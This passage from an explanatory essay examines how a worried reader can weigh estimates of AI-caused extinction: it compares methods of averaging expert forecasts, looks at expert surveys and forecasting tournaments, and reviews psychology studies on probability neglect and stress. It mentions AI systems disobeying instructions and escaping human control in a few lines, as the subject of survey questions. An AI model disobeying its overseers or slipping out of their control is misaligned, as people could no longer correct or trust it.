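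Holding firm is hard to justify when both people think the arguments favour them, as they usually do. Lackey can ignore her colleague because hardly anything is more certain than simple arithmetic, but nobody's estimate of extinction is nearly that certain. Two friends who have read the same few articles about AI should therefore probably move their estimates towards each other. A beginner who disagrees with a specialist has even less reason to hold firm, and most philosophers think she should move at least some way towards the specialist's view. On AI, however, she has to choose which specialist to move towards. The commentator Richard Hanania writes that outsiders can probably trust experts who agree, but that the experts on this subject can't agree on anything.

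### Three ways to combine the same estimates

She could avoid choosing by combining several estimates. Suppose she finds three specialists who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, 5% and 90%.

The mean, which is the sum divided by three, is about 32%. The median, or middle figure, is 5%. Many forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of the odds. To use it, she turns each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event won't happen, so that 90% becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. She multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and turns the result back into a probability:

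0.00503 × 0.0526 × 9 ≈ 0.00238

cube root ≈ 0.134

0.134 ÷ 1.134 ≈ 12%

She now has 5%, 12% and 32% from the same three people, depending on how she combines their estimates. She can therefore choose the method that gives the result she wants, such as the median to help her sleep or the mean to alarm her brother.

There are real arguments for each method. The mean barely changes when a very low estimate gets even lower. If the most relaxed specialist changed his figure from 0.5% to 0.05%, the mean would stay at about 32%, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall from 12% to about 6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, defends the mean. The mean is the right choice if you believe that one expert has a sound model and the others add nothing, but you have no idea which one. The geometric method can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the post's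 example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric method assigns every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

A commenter replied that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median and the geometric method consistently beat the mean on single yes-or-no questions. That result helps with questions that can be scored later, but not with extinction.

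None of the three methods is correct if the experts have found separate evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts each discover something different that lowers their own estimate to 25%. Their combined evidence should lower the estimate to 10%, which is below either expert's figure. If everyone had started at 10% and the two experts had each gone up to 25%, the combined estimate would be 50%.

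Specialists in AI risk mostly argue over the same public evidence, and their figures differ because they disagree about how advanced AI will behave. That is a reason to use the mean, which gives the most frightening answer. But a simple mean gives all three specialists equal weight, and 30 of its 32 percentage points come from the one who said 90%. If she gives that specialist a tenth of the weight and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the answer drops to about 11%. She still has to decide how far to trust the most alarmed specialist, which is the decision Garfinkel was trying to help people make.

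### Counting the same opinion ten times

All of these methods go wrong if some estimates are copies. If ten people took their figure from Yudkowsky without checking his reasoning, their ten figures should count as one estimate. The table uses the same three estimates, first with each counted once and then with one counted ten times.

| Method | Each counted once | 90% counted ten times | 0.5% counted ten times |
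|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32% | 75% | 8% |
| Median | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 12% | 76% | 1% |

Copied estimates are hard to spot because people rarely say where they got their number. A reader who saw Hubinger's figure in dozens of news outlets could easily think dozens of people had confirmed it. Similarly, ten columnists who all cite one low forecast have not confirmed it independently. Hinton's remark that 10% was "not unreasonable" adds something, since he has studied neural networks for decades. But Prospect magazine recounts that an interviewer had put Hubinger's estimate to him, so he was judging someone else's number rather than giving one he had reached separately.

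Somebody who examines an argument and agrees with it provides some new evidence. A second forensic scientist who studies the same fingerprints and reaches the same verdict makes a mistake less likely, though she tells us less than a new witness would. Ngo has a related worry that if we reward people for moderate, well-behaved estimates, we will favour those who have already adjusted their views to match everyone else's, and end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring. He and Lewis both want specialists to say what they would think on their own.

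### Who goes into the field

Even independent estimates can mislead if the people making them are an unusual group. Garfinkel suspects, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that those who study AI risk include too many who feared it to begin with. In an invented example, twenty of a hundred well-informed people put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other eighty put it at 2%, so the average is about 12%. Half of the worried people take up the subject professionally, but only one in twenty of the others do. The field then consists of ten worried people and four unworried ones, and its average is about 36%, although nobody has changed their mind.

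This is a reason to discount a high average somewhat, though we can't work out how much from the average alone. It doesn't prove that the specialists are wrong. Some of them became worried because they studied the arguments, just as a doctor may worry about a disease because she knows what it does.

People who build or sell AI have salaries and shares to protect. Those who think the danger intolerable may refuse to join an AI company or resign, as Coxon did, which leaves calmer people at these companies. Some people who only write about AI also receive money from the industry. Hanania's post carries an advertisement from its sponsor, the AI company Mechanize, for engineering jobs paying $300,000 to $400,000 a year. His readers should know about the advertisement, though it doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

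It is harder to say which way these interests push. We might trust an employee more when he says his company's product might kill everyone, because he seems to be speaking against his own interest. But the writer in Prospect argues that tech companies benefit from the idea that their inventions are almost too powerful to control. On this view, both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers advertise the technology. If critics can explain both alarming and soothing statements as attempts to sell the product, we can learn very little about the risk from a company's motives.

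### Who counts as an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five things a beginner could look at when experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts side with them, what qualified judges think of them (including their formal credentials), their interests, and their past record. All five are hard to use for AI catastrophe. A beginner who could judge the arguments would hardly need an expert. The other experts are divided, and some are repeating each other. The experts' interests are hard to interpret, and their records cover different kinds of questions. People also disagree about which credentials are relevant.

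The best case for trusting industry researchers is that, unlike outsiders, they work with systems before release and know how their employers make decisions. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do anytime soon. But in a passage that Talking Points Memo quoted, he called Coxon's account a "disconcerting (and plausible)" firsthand view of dangerous thinking at two leading companies. The site's writer warned fellow sceptics that dismissing everything as hype suits their assumptions too well.

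The case against relying on alarmed insiders is that extinction involves much more than software. Marcus says most of them know very little about the fields a disaster would have to involve. Someone who trains language models may have no idea how hard it is to spread a lethal virus or keep control of an electricity grid. The writer in Prospect complains that interviewers assume the people who make the technology know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and says we need many different kinds of expertise. Brilliance in one field also doesn't automatically carry over to another. According to Prospect, very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious.

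Both sides have a point, because "will AI kill everyone?" involves several questions, and each has different experts. Researchers at AI companies are probably the best people to ask how quickly their systems are improving and how often those systems disobey instructions. A virologist knows more about whether a pathogen could kill everyone, and a political scientist may know more about whether governments would step in. A reader who wants to borrow opinions could ask each of them about their own subject, but she would still have to put the answers together herself. A virologist who doubts that a virus could kill everyone hasn't ruled out the other ways AI might do it.

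## What surveys and forecasting panels show

A reader who can't decide which specialist to trust can turn to surveys of hundreds or thousands of people. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, as she explains in the group's *FAQ* on its methods.

### What AI researchers answered

Grace's team carried out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the month of Hubinger's post. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and analysed 1,580 replies. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was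 18.3%.

The answers behind these averages vary widely. According to the quartiles that Hanania quotes, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, with some answering 100%. Someone who adopts 10% as "what the experts think" is adopting a middle value that most of the researchers don't hold.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous round, which had 2,778 participants in October 2023. Those who answered the same question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median doubled in fourteen months, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest change of opinion near the middle can move the median from one to the other. "Experts double their estimate of extinction" would be a fair headline about the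 median, but it would frighten people more than the change warrants.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 2% or 50%.

### Who replies

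Only about one in ten of the people Grace's team invited in 2024 replied. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. Christiano gave an example in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 round. Roughly 40% of respondents in that round gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance, but if such people were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, their real share would be about 20%. For instance, if 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and 15% of them reply but only 5% of the others do, the survey receives 30 worried answers and 40 unworried ones, so about 43% of respondents are worried.

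The team checked for this kind of bias and reports in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors* that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is somewhat reassuring, although there is no way to find out how worried the non-respondents were. Other biases may work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. We don't know whether those researchers would have raised or lowered the average.

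*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in a self-selected audience. Before an event at Harvard, attendees answered an adapted version of the same question. Their mean was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. The slightly different wording and advances in AI since then may explain some of the gap, but people who attend such an event are also unlikely to be typical. A frightened person whose friends and social media feeds are full of people frightened of AI sees a similarly skewed sample of opinion. She may have good reasons for her estimate, but the number of people around her who share it is weak evidence that it is right.

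### What counts as a catastrophe

Grace's question covers extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so we can't tell how much of the 10% is for extinction. It also has no deadline. In 2023 her team also asked a version limited to the next hundred years, and the median was again 5%. Perhaps researchers expect any disaster to come within a century, or perhaps they gave the same round number without thinking much about dates.

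Researchers' forecasts of progress show a stranger effect of wording. In the 2024 round, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation instead, the date moved to 2098. It is hard to see why machines that can do every task would need another 56 years to be able to do every job, and Portfolio reports that Grace's team isn't sure why the answers differ so much. People can therefore use the same survey to calm themselves, by quoting 2098, or to alarm others, by quoting 2042.

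Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

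| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

When the experts didn't have to assume a particular pace of AI progress, their median estimate was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The assumed pace alone changes the 2050 figure by a factor of five, so a reader who wants to use these numbers has to decide how fast she thinks AI is moving. In their written comments, the panelists mostly agree that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagree about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one kills a tenth of humanity.

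Estimates are much higher for less severe events. In the same panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So superforecasters, who are known for their low estimates of extinction, still expect AI to cause accidents and attacks, but doubt that these will lead to extinction.

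News reports often call much smaller events catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a panel of 272 experts that MIT researchers ran in late 2025. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. That sounds far worse than 0.3%, but a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses and killed nobody would count. Someone who reads only the headline may fear that her family will die, even though some of the experts were thinking of a financial crash.

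### Four months of argument

Experts and superforecasters might give different numbers simply because they haven't heard each other's reasons. The institute tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and revised them over four stages of discussion, according to a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

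The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at 3% and 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds much, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries. Some participants, most of them superforecasters, gave certain kinds of extinction a probability of exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which examines the individual answers, calls this unreasonable because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. They presumably meant that the chance was negligible.

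Longterm Wiki also reports that participants who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This may be mildly reassuring because it suggests that the less worried forecasters understood other people's views, though knowing what people believe about extinction is a different skill from judging how likely it is.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. It brought together eleven people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were worried about it, to find out why they disagreed. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so they hadn't necessarily found the sceptics' arguments any more convincing.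 A frightened reader could likewise lower her estimate when a government passes a strict safety law, but she would also have to raise it when a government repeals one.

Months of paid argument barely moved most of these forecasters, so a frightened person shouldn't expect one more evening of reading to settle the matter. She also shouldn't assume that people who still disagree with her have read too little, since both groups in the tournament had plenty of time to hear the other side.

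### Percentages, odds and words

In a side project on the public, part of the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked them to answer in odds, such as one in a thousand or one in a million. The median fell to one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

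The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the examples and how much from the odds. Percentages make tiny probabilities awkward to express. A person who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1%, because it feels like the bottom of the scale and few people would think of writing 0.0000067%. But a list of remote dangers may also make any danger seem remote, so the lower answer isn't necessarily what people believed. Most of them probably had no definite estimate beforehand and made one up to fit the question.

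Specialists may be less suggestible. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He thought it mattered less for the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but he offered it only as his personal opinion.

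Anyone can try a similar test on herself. If she believes there is a 10% chance of extinction, she should be equally willing to call it one in ten, and to say it is more likely than rolling two sixes with a pair of dice, which happens about 3% of the time. If one of these sounds right and another sounds ridiculous, she probably believed the original 10% less firmly than she thought.

Pollsters usually ask people to choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely" rather than give a probability. In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, and that 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. In 2022, the 912 graduates' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by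 AI was 2%. People may well have become more frightened in those three years, but "somewhat likely" is also vague, and a person who chooses it may never have considered whether she means 5% or 50%.

The public's answers are also hard to reconcile. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median member of the public gave only a 35% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Anything that destroyed humanity would meet that condition. The surveys used different samples, and YouGov's respondents may have been thinking of a time after 2050. Still, someone who learns that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity shouldn't conclude that most Americans have estimated the risk and put it above 50%.

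### Estimates from AI systems

A worried person can now ask a chatbot for its estimate at any hour. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models Grace's question without letting them search the web. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers who answered the same question in 2023 were far more divided, with the middle 90% of their answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

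Kauk doubts that the models reached their similar answers independently. They learned from much of the same text, which probably included Grace's surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Someone who reads about the researchers' median and then asks three chatbots to check it may get the same number three times without learning anything new.

By this point she could have seen the figure of 10% in several sources. Hubinger put the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years at more than 10%. The researchers' 10% also covered outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and it had no deadline. The institute's experts gave a 10% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2100, but only if AI advances rapidly. These figures don't confirm one another, because they describe different events.

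The institute uses AI models more carefully in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which it launched in September. Every week, several leading models each search the web, read sources and submit a probability with their reasons. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of the world's population at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, they gave 8.5% by 2050. Their estimates for AI are closer to those of the institute's human experts than to Kauk's 10%, partly because the event is more specific and has a date. The models may also have found the experts' forecasts online, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

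### What a forecasting record is worth

The institute says that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, though researchers don't yet know how much their accuracy drops on less ordinary ones. Extinction is about as far from an ordinary question as possible, so a good record on elections is little guide to how well a forecaster, human or AI, can predict it.

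Superforecasters have also had trouble forecasting AI itself. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to a set of AI advances that later happened, while experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too cautious, superforecasters more so. The comparison covers only advances that happened, so it favors anyone who expected a lot of progress by leaving out the advances they wrongly predicted. Even so, a reader who adopted 0.38% because superforecasters are usually right should be a little less confident in it. The same evidence is not a good reason to switch to the experts' 3%, since someone can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether it will kill people.

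Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel and thinks its work extremely valuable, but he rejects such panels' figures for extinction. When he and Kapoor republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they wrote that the estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. Asking more people doesn't solve this. If none of a thousand researchers has a reliable way to calculate the risk, the median of their answers may be a bad measure of the danger, even though it accurately measures their opinion.

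The surveys are more useful to someone whose estimate is extreme. A person who is 95% sure that AI will kill everyone is more pessimistic than nearly all the researchers who answered in 2023, and she should be much less sure unless she knows something they don't. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million disagrees with the three-quarters of researchers who answered 1% or more in 2024, and should also be less sure. Only the first person is likely to find the revision a relief. The surveys give little reason to prefer one number to another between about 1% and 25%.

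## Experiments on how numbers, ranges and words affect fear

Experiments with electric shocks, medicines and cancer risks suggest that fear is only loosely related to the probability of harm. A person who lowers her estimate of catastrophe from 30% to 10% might therefore feel less relief than she expects.

### Paying to avoid a shock

The best-known experiment comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Some participants imagined that they were about to join a study with a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Others imagined a study with a chance of a $20 penalty. They all said how much they would pay to get out of it. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, gives the median payments:

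| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain penalty as to avoid an unlikely one. When the threat was an electric shock, they would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid the near-certain one. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. When an outcome stirs strong feelings, people focus on how bad it is and think little about how likely it is.

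Each participant in that study saw only one probability, and a 1% chance is hard to judge with nothing to compare it to. Someone who revises her estimate from 30% to 10% knows both numbers. But Sunstein also describes studies in which the same people considered several risks, and their answers still changed much less than the risks did. In one, they would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first cut is three times as large.

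Sunstein's experiment gives weaker support to the idea that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average amount from about $71 to $194. When it was described gruesomely, the average rose from about $133 to $241, a smaller proportional increase, as he had predicted. But the difference between the two increases could have been due to chance, and even the students who read the plain description would pay less than three times as much to remove a risk ten times as large.

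A large project in 2018 tested another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's predictions, that emotionally attractive outcomes gain appeal when they are uncertain. It found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of repeated studies. The test involved pleasant outcomes, so it doesn't refute the shock result, but it is a reason not to rely on the 2001 paper alone.

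*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) compared money and medical harms more carefully. Forty students in Basel first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause these side effects, and between pairs of lotteries in which they might lose the sums they had named.

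Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, and another has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. Multiplying each sum by its probability gives an average loss of 3 francs for the first drug and 2.50 for the second, so the second is slightly better. A student who ignores the probabilities will choose the first, because they mind fever less than insomnia. On average, students reversed their preference 46% of the time between the drug version of a problem and the money version, which replaced the side effects with equivalent sums. Pachur and colleagues classified 45% of the students as ignoring probabilities when choosing between drugs, compared with 5% when choosing between monetary losses.

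In a later study of 96 students, those shares were 21% and 76%. The students had to click on boxes to reveal each outcome and each probability. With money, they looked at both equally often. With side effects, they still looked at probabilities almost as often as outcomes, 4 times per problem compared with about 4.5. A model in which people respond weakly to differences in probability fitted the drug choices about as well as one in which they ignore probabilities.

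### Fear and the number

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguish the dread people feel now, when they think about a risk, from the emotions they expect to feel later if things go badly. Someone may pay $7 to avoid a slight chance of a shock because she knows she would hate it, without being afraid as she answers. Choices and payments therefore don't measure the fear people feel now, which is what someone lying awake over AI wants to relieve.

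Sunstein cites two kinds of study that come closer to measuring how probability affects fear. In the first, people waited through a countdown for a possible shock while researchers measured their bodily arousal. People reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made no difference. In the second, people said how much they would pay for risky investments. Their prices reflected the probability of losing money, but their reported worry barely changed with it. A person who lowers her estimate of AI catastrophe from 30% to 10% could likewise use the new number to decide how much to save for retirement and still feel nearly as frightened as before.

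Lowering an estimate to zero may affect fear differently from lowering it part of the way. People will pay much more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%. They tend to sort dangers into safe and unsafe. When researchers offered insurance against unlikely losses, many people treated a risk below a certain level as if it didn't exist and would pay almost nothing, but above that level they would pay far more than the cover was worth. Someone who lowers her estimate of AI catastrophe from 30% to 10% probably still thinks of AI as unsafe. She might get more relief from lowering it to 0.1%, or from deciding that the idea is nonsense, but she would need much better reasons for a revision that large. This may be one reason people who start by doubting a figure so easily end up treating the risk as zero.

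AI also has many of the features that make a danger frightening at any probability. A column in the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, citing a review by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, says people see a risk as greater if it is uncontrollable, new, poorly understood, possibly fatal or potentially catastrophic, or if the harm is delayed. The columnist says AI has all of these features. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the stated risk was identical. The choice of hazard changed their sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. When the researchers added comparisons with everyday risks, the choice of hazard still mattered about as much as a 2,000-fold difference.

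Sunstein cites studies in which people became more concerned about a remote danger after discussing it, even when most of what they heard was trustworthy reassurance. He thinks the conversation made the danger easier to picture. In another study, people given high and low estimates of a risk from different sources gave more weight to the high one, whether it came from industry or the government. Someone who tries to calm herself by reading Yudkowsky's 95% alongside the superforecasters' 0.38% may therefore remember mainly the 95%.

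Medical studies are less discouraging. In *Psychological impact of providing women with personalised 10-year breast cancer risk estimates*, women who learned that their risk was average or below were less anxious than women still waiting for their results. Women who learned that it was moderate, the next category up, were about as anxious as those still waiting. So anxiety depended on the result, although the women may have been responding more to the category than to the percentage. Women with results worried slightly more about cancer in particular than those without. Only 36% of the women returned the questionnaires, and most of those who did weren't very anxious.

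The review *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information* includes 13 randomised trials that measured worry or fear about cancer. Ten found no significant change and three found a reduction. In one of those three, scores on a worry scale fell from 5.6 to 4.7 among women who received risk information in person, and from 5.5 to 5.1 among those who received none. The information came with counselling, so the risk estimate itself may not have caused the larger drop. These trials suggest that an individual risk estimate rarely makes people more afraid, at least when a clinic bases it on patient records.

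### Stress and even odds

The women who were still waiting were about as anxious as women who had received moderately bad news, which suggests that not knowing is stressful in itself. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) examined this kind of stress in 45 healthy adults aged 19 to 35 in London.

On each of 320 trials, a participant saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether a snake was underneath. If there was a snake, she received a painful shock to the hand, whatever she had guessed. Each correct guess earned her five pence. The two rocks' chances of hiding a snake always added up to 100%. Every 26 to 38 trials the odds changed without warning, between 90/10, 70/30 and 50/50, so she had to keep relearning them. She rated her stress 65 times. The researchers also measured how much participants sweated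 and, in about half of them, how wide their pupils were.

They estimated from each person's guesses how likely she thought a shock was, and calculated her uncertainty as

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

where p is her estimate. This is highest at 50%, where it comes to 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. People reported the most stress when their uncertainty was highest. Their pupils and sweating followed the same pattern, with a peak near even odds and lower readings towards either end. Recent shocks raised the stress ratings too. A model that combined the uncertainty, the recent shocks and the previous rating explained about a quarter of the variation in them.

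If fear of AI worked in the same way, some revisions would raise stress and others would lower it:

| Revision | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|
| From 95% to 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| From 30% to 10% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| From 10% to 2% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| From 10% to "it could go either way" (50%) | 0.09 | 0.25 |

By this formula, the person who is 95% sure that AI will kill everyone would become more stressed as she moved toward 50%, and would be less stressed than when she began only if she got below 5%. Yet the surveys of researchers give her the strongest reason to lower her estimate. Someone who gives up Hubinger's 10% because nobody can know could also feel worse, if she starts to think of extinction as a coin toss. For people who begin below 50% and move down, the formula predicts some relief.

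The experiment is weak evidence for the first of these predictions. De Berker and colleagues mainly compared this kind of uncertainty with surprise and two other kinds of uncertainty, not with the probability of a shock. Because the rocks were opposites, a participant who saw both equally often would have received a shock on about half the trials throughout. The rock she saw predicted the shock fairly reliably when the odds were 90/10, but not at all when they were 50/50. The stress ratings may therefore be better evidence of the value of a warning than of whether people prefer certain harm to even odds. In an older experiment that Pachur and colleagues cite, people's hearts beat equally fast before a shock that was certain and one that was 50% likely.

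Waiting for extinction is also very different from waiting for a shock. The participants found out within seconds whether they had guessed right, hundreds of times, and could learn from it. Those whose stress followed the uncertainty most closely also made the best guesses, so some of the stress may have helped them pay attention. A person worried about AI may wait for years without such feedback. A participant who is sure that a shock is coming also knows that it will soon be over and that she will be fine, whereas someone who is sure that everybody will die may feel grief or hopelessness, which a question about stress could easily miss. De Berker and colleagues say that lasting stress may not behave like the brief stress they studied.

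A person worried about AI is unsure of the odds as well as the outcome. The London participants also had to work out the odds. How close the odds seemed to 50/50 predicted their stress better than their doubt about the odds did. So a person who keeps her estimate at 10% but decides it is only a rough guess may not become more stressed, provided she doesn't start treating it as 50%.

### A single figure or a range

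Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% could instead say "somewhere between 1% and 25%". The range more honestly reflects how little anyone knows, but it may not be more comforting. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises focus groups that Paul Han and colleagues held with 48 American adults. Most participants found it more worrying to hear that their risk of colon cancer was between 5% and 13% than to hear that it was 9%. For others, the range was less worrying or made no difference.

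Han's team then tested this in experiments. People who read the range as text worried more and thought their risk was higher than people who read only a single figure. When the range appeared on a bar graph running from 0 to 100%, people worried less. A follow-up experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph. The graph may have helped in the first case because it showed how much of the scale lay above 13%, but the results are too inconsistent to recommend graphing one's p(doom) to reduce fear.

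The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the range caused more worry among less optimistic people, who may also be the most likely to fear AI. They may focus on the top of the range. If so, a reader who replaces 10% with "1% to 25%" has given herself a more frightening number to think about, although her best estimate hasn't changed.

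A range that starts at zero can also increase worry. In a study that the same guidance describes, people worried slightly more about a danger when its lowest estimate was zero than when it was one in ten million. When they saw a zero, they were inclined to agree that the government could be wrong and that the true risk was higher. A sceptic who tells a frightened friend that the risk is "anywhere from zero to 10%" may get the same reaction.

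When experts revise a probability, readers also tend to expect further changes in the same direction. Someone who hears that the median in Grace's surveys has risen from 5% to 10% may therefore worry about further rises as well as about the 10%. If the same thing happens with a person's own revisions, she may feel more relief if her estimate falls from 20% to 10% than if she had held 10% all along. That relief would partly depend on expecting the estimate to keep falling, which she probably couldn't defend, because any good reason to expect a lower estimate next month would be a reason to lower it now.

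Doctors face a similar problem when they can't give a firm diagnosis. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people watched videos of a doctor discussing a headache. Hearing about unlikely but frightening causes worried some of them. Others were reassured, and one explained that the fuller account showed how thorough the investigation had been and that there was "probably no serious cause". For that viewer, the uncertainty came with a reassuring conclusion, which a frightened person doesn't get from hearing only that nobody understands AI.

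### Words, and "one in ten"

Some people avoid numbers and say that extinction is "unlikely". Such words are vague, as the polls about AI showed, and experts can't easily make them precise by publishing definitions. David Budescu and colleagues studied how people read the probability phrases in United Nations climate reports, which have official numerical definitions. Readers tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50% than the definitions specified. A researcher who calls extinction "very unlikely" to reassure the public may therefore leave some people with a higher estimate than he intended. These studies measured what people understood, so they don't show whether a phrase frightens anyone less than a number does.

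A person who tells herself that a catastrophe is "unlikely" may change what she means by the word without noticing. She may first use it for 10% and later take comfort from it as though it meant 0.1%. If she also keeps the number, she can check whether her estimate has changed or only her feeling about the word.

Stating the chance that the bad outcome won't happen seems safer. *The co-development of personalised 10-year breast cancer risk communications* reports that women reading draft letters about their risk disliked seeing how many women would develop cancer, which made them anxious, and suggested stating how many would not. One woman at higher risk called it "quite a powerful statement" that her chance of staying free of the disease was between 74% and 92%. The women were commenting on drafts, and nobody measured whether the new wording made women calmer once they had their results.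 But a 10% chance of extinction is the same as a 90% chance of no extinction, so a reader who finds the second version less frightening can use it without changing what she believes. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10%, so she would have to restate it as "less than 90%".

Doctors often explain a percentage by describing a group of people. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* gives the example of a patient with a 30% risk of dying within five years, whose doctor might say that of 100 people like her, 70 would still be alive then and 30 would not. "One in ten" may likewise make a risk feel more real than "10%", because it brings to mind ten people, one of whom dies. That picture is wrong for extinction, in which either everyone dies or, at least from this cause, nobody does. A reader who imagines one person in her office dying has pictured something much less terrible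 than Hubinger meant. If she then imagines everyone in the office dying, she has pictured the outcome he meant, but one he thinks probably won't happen.

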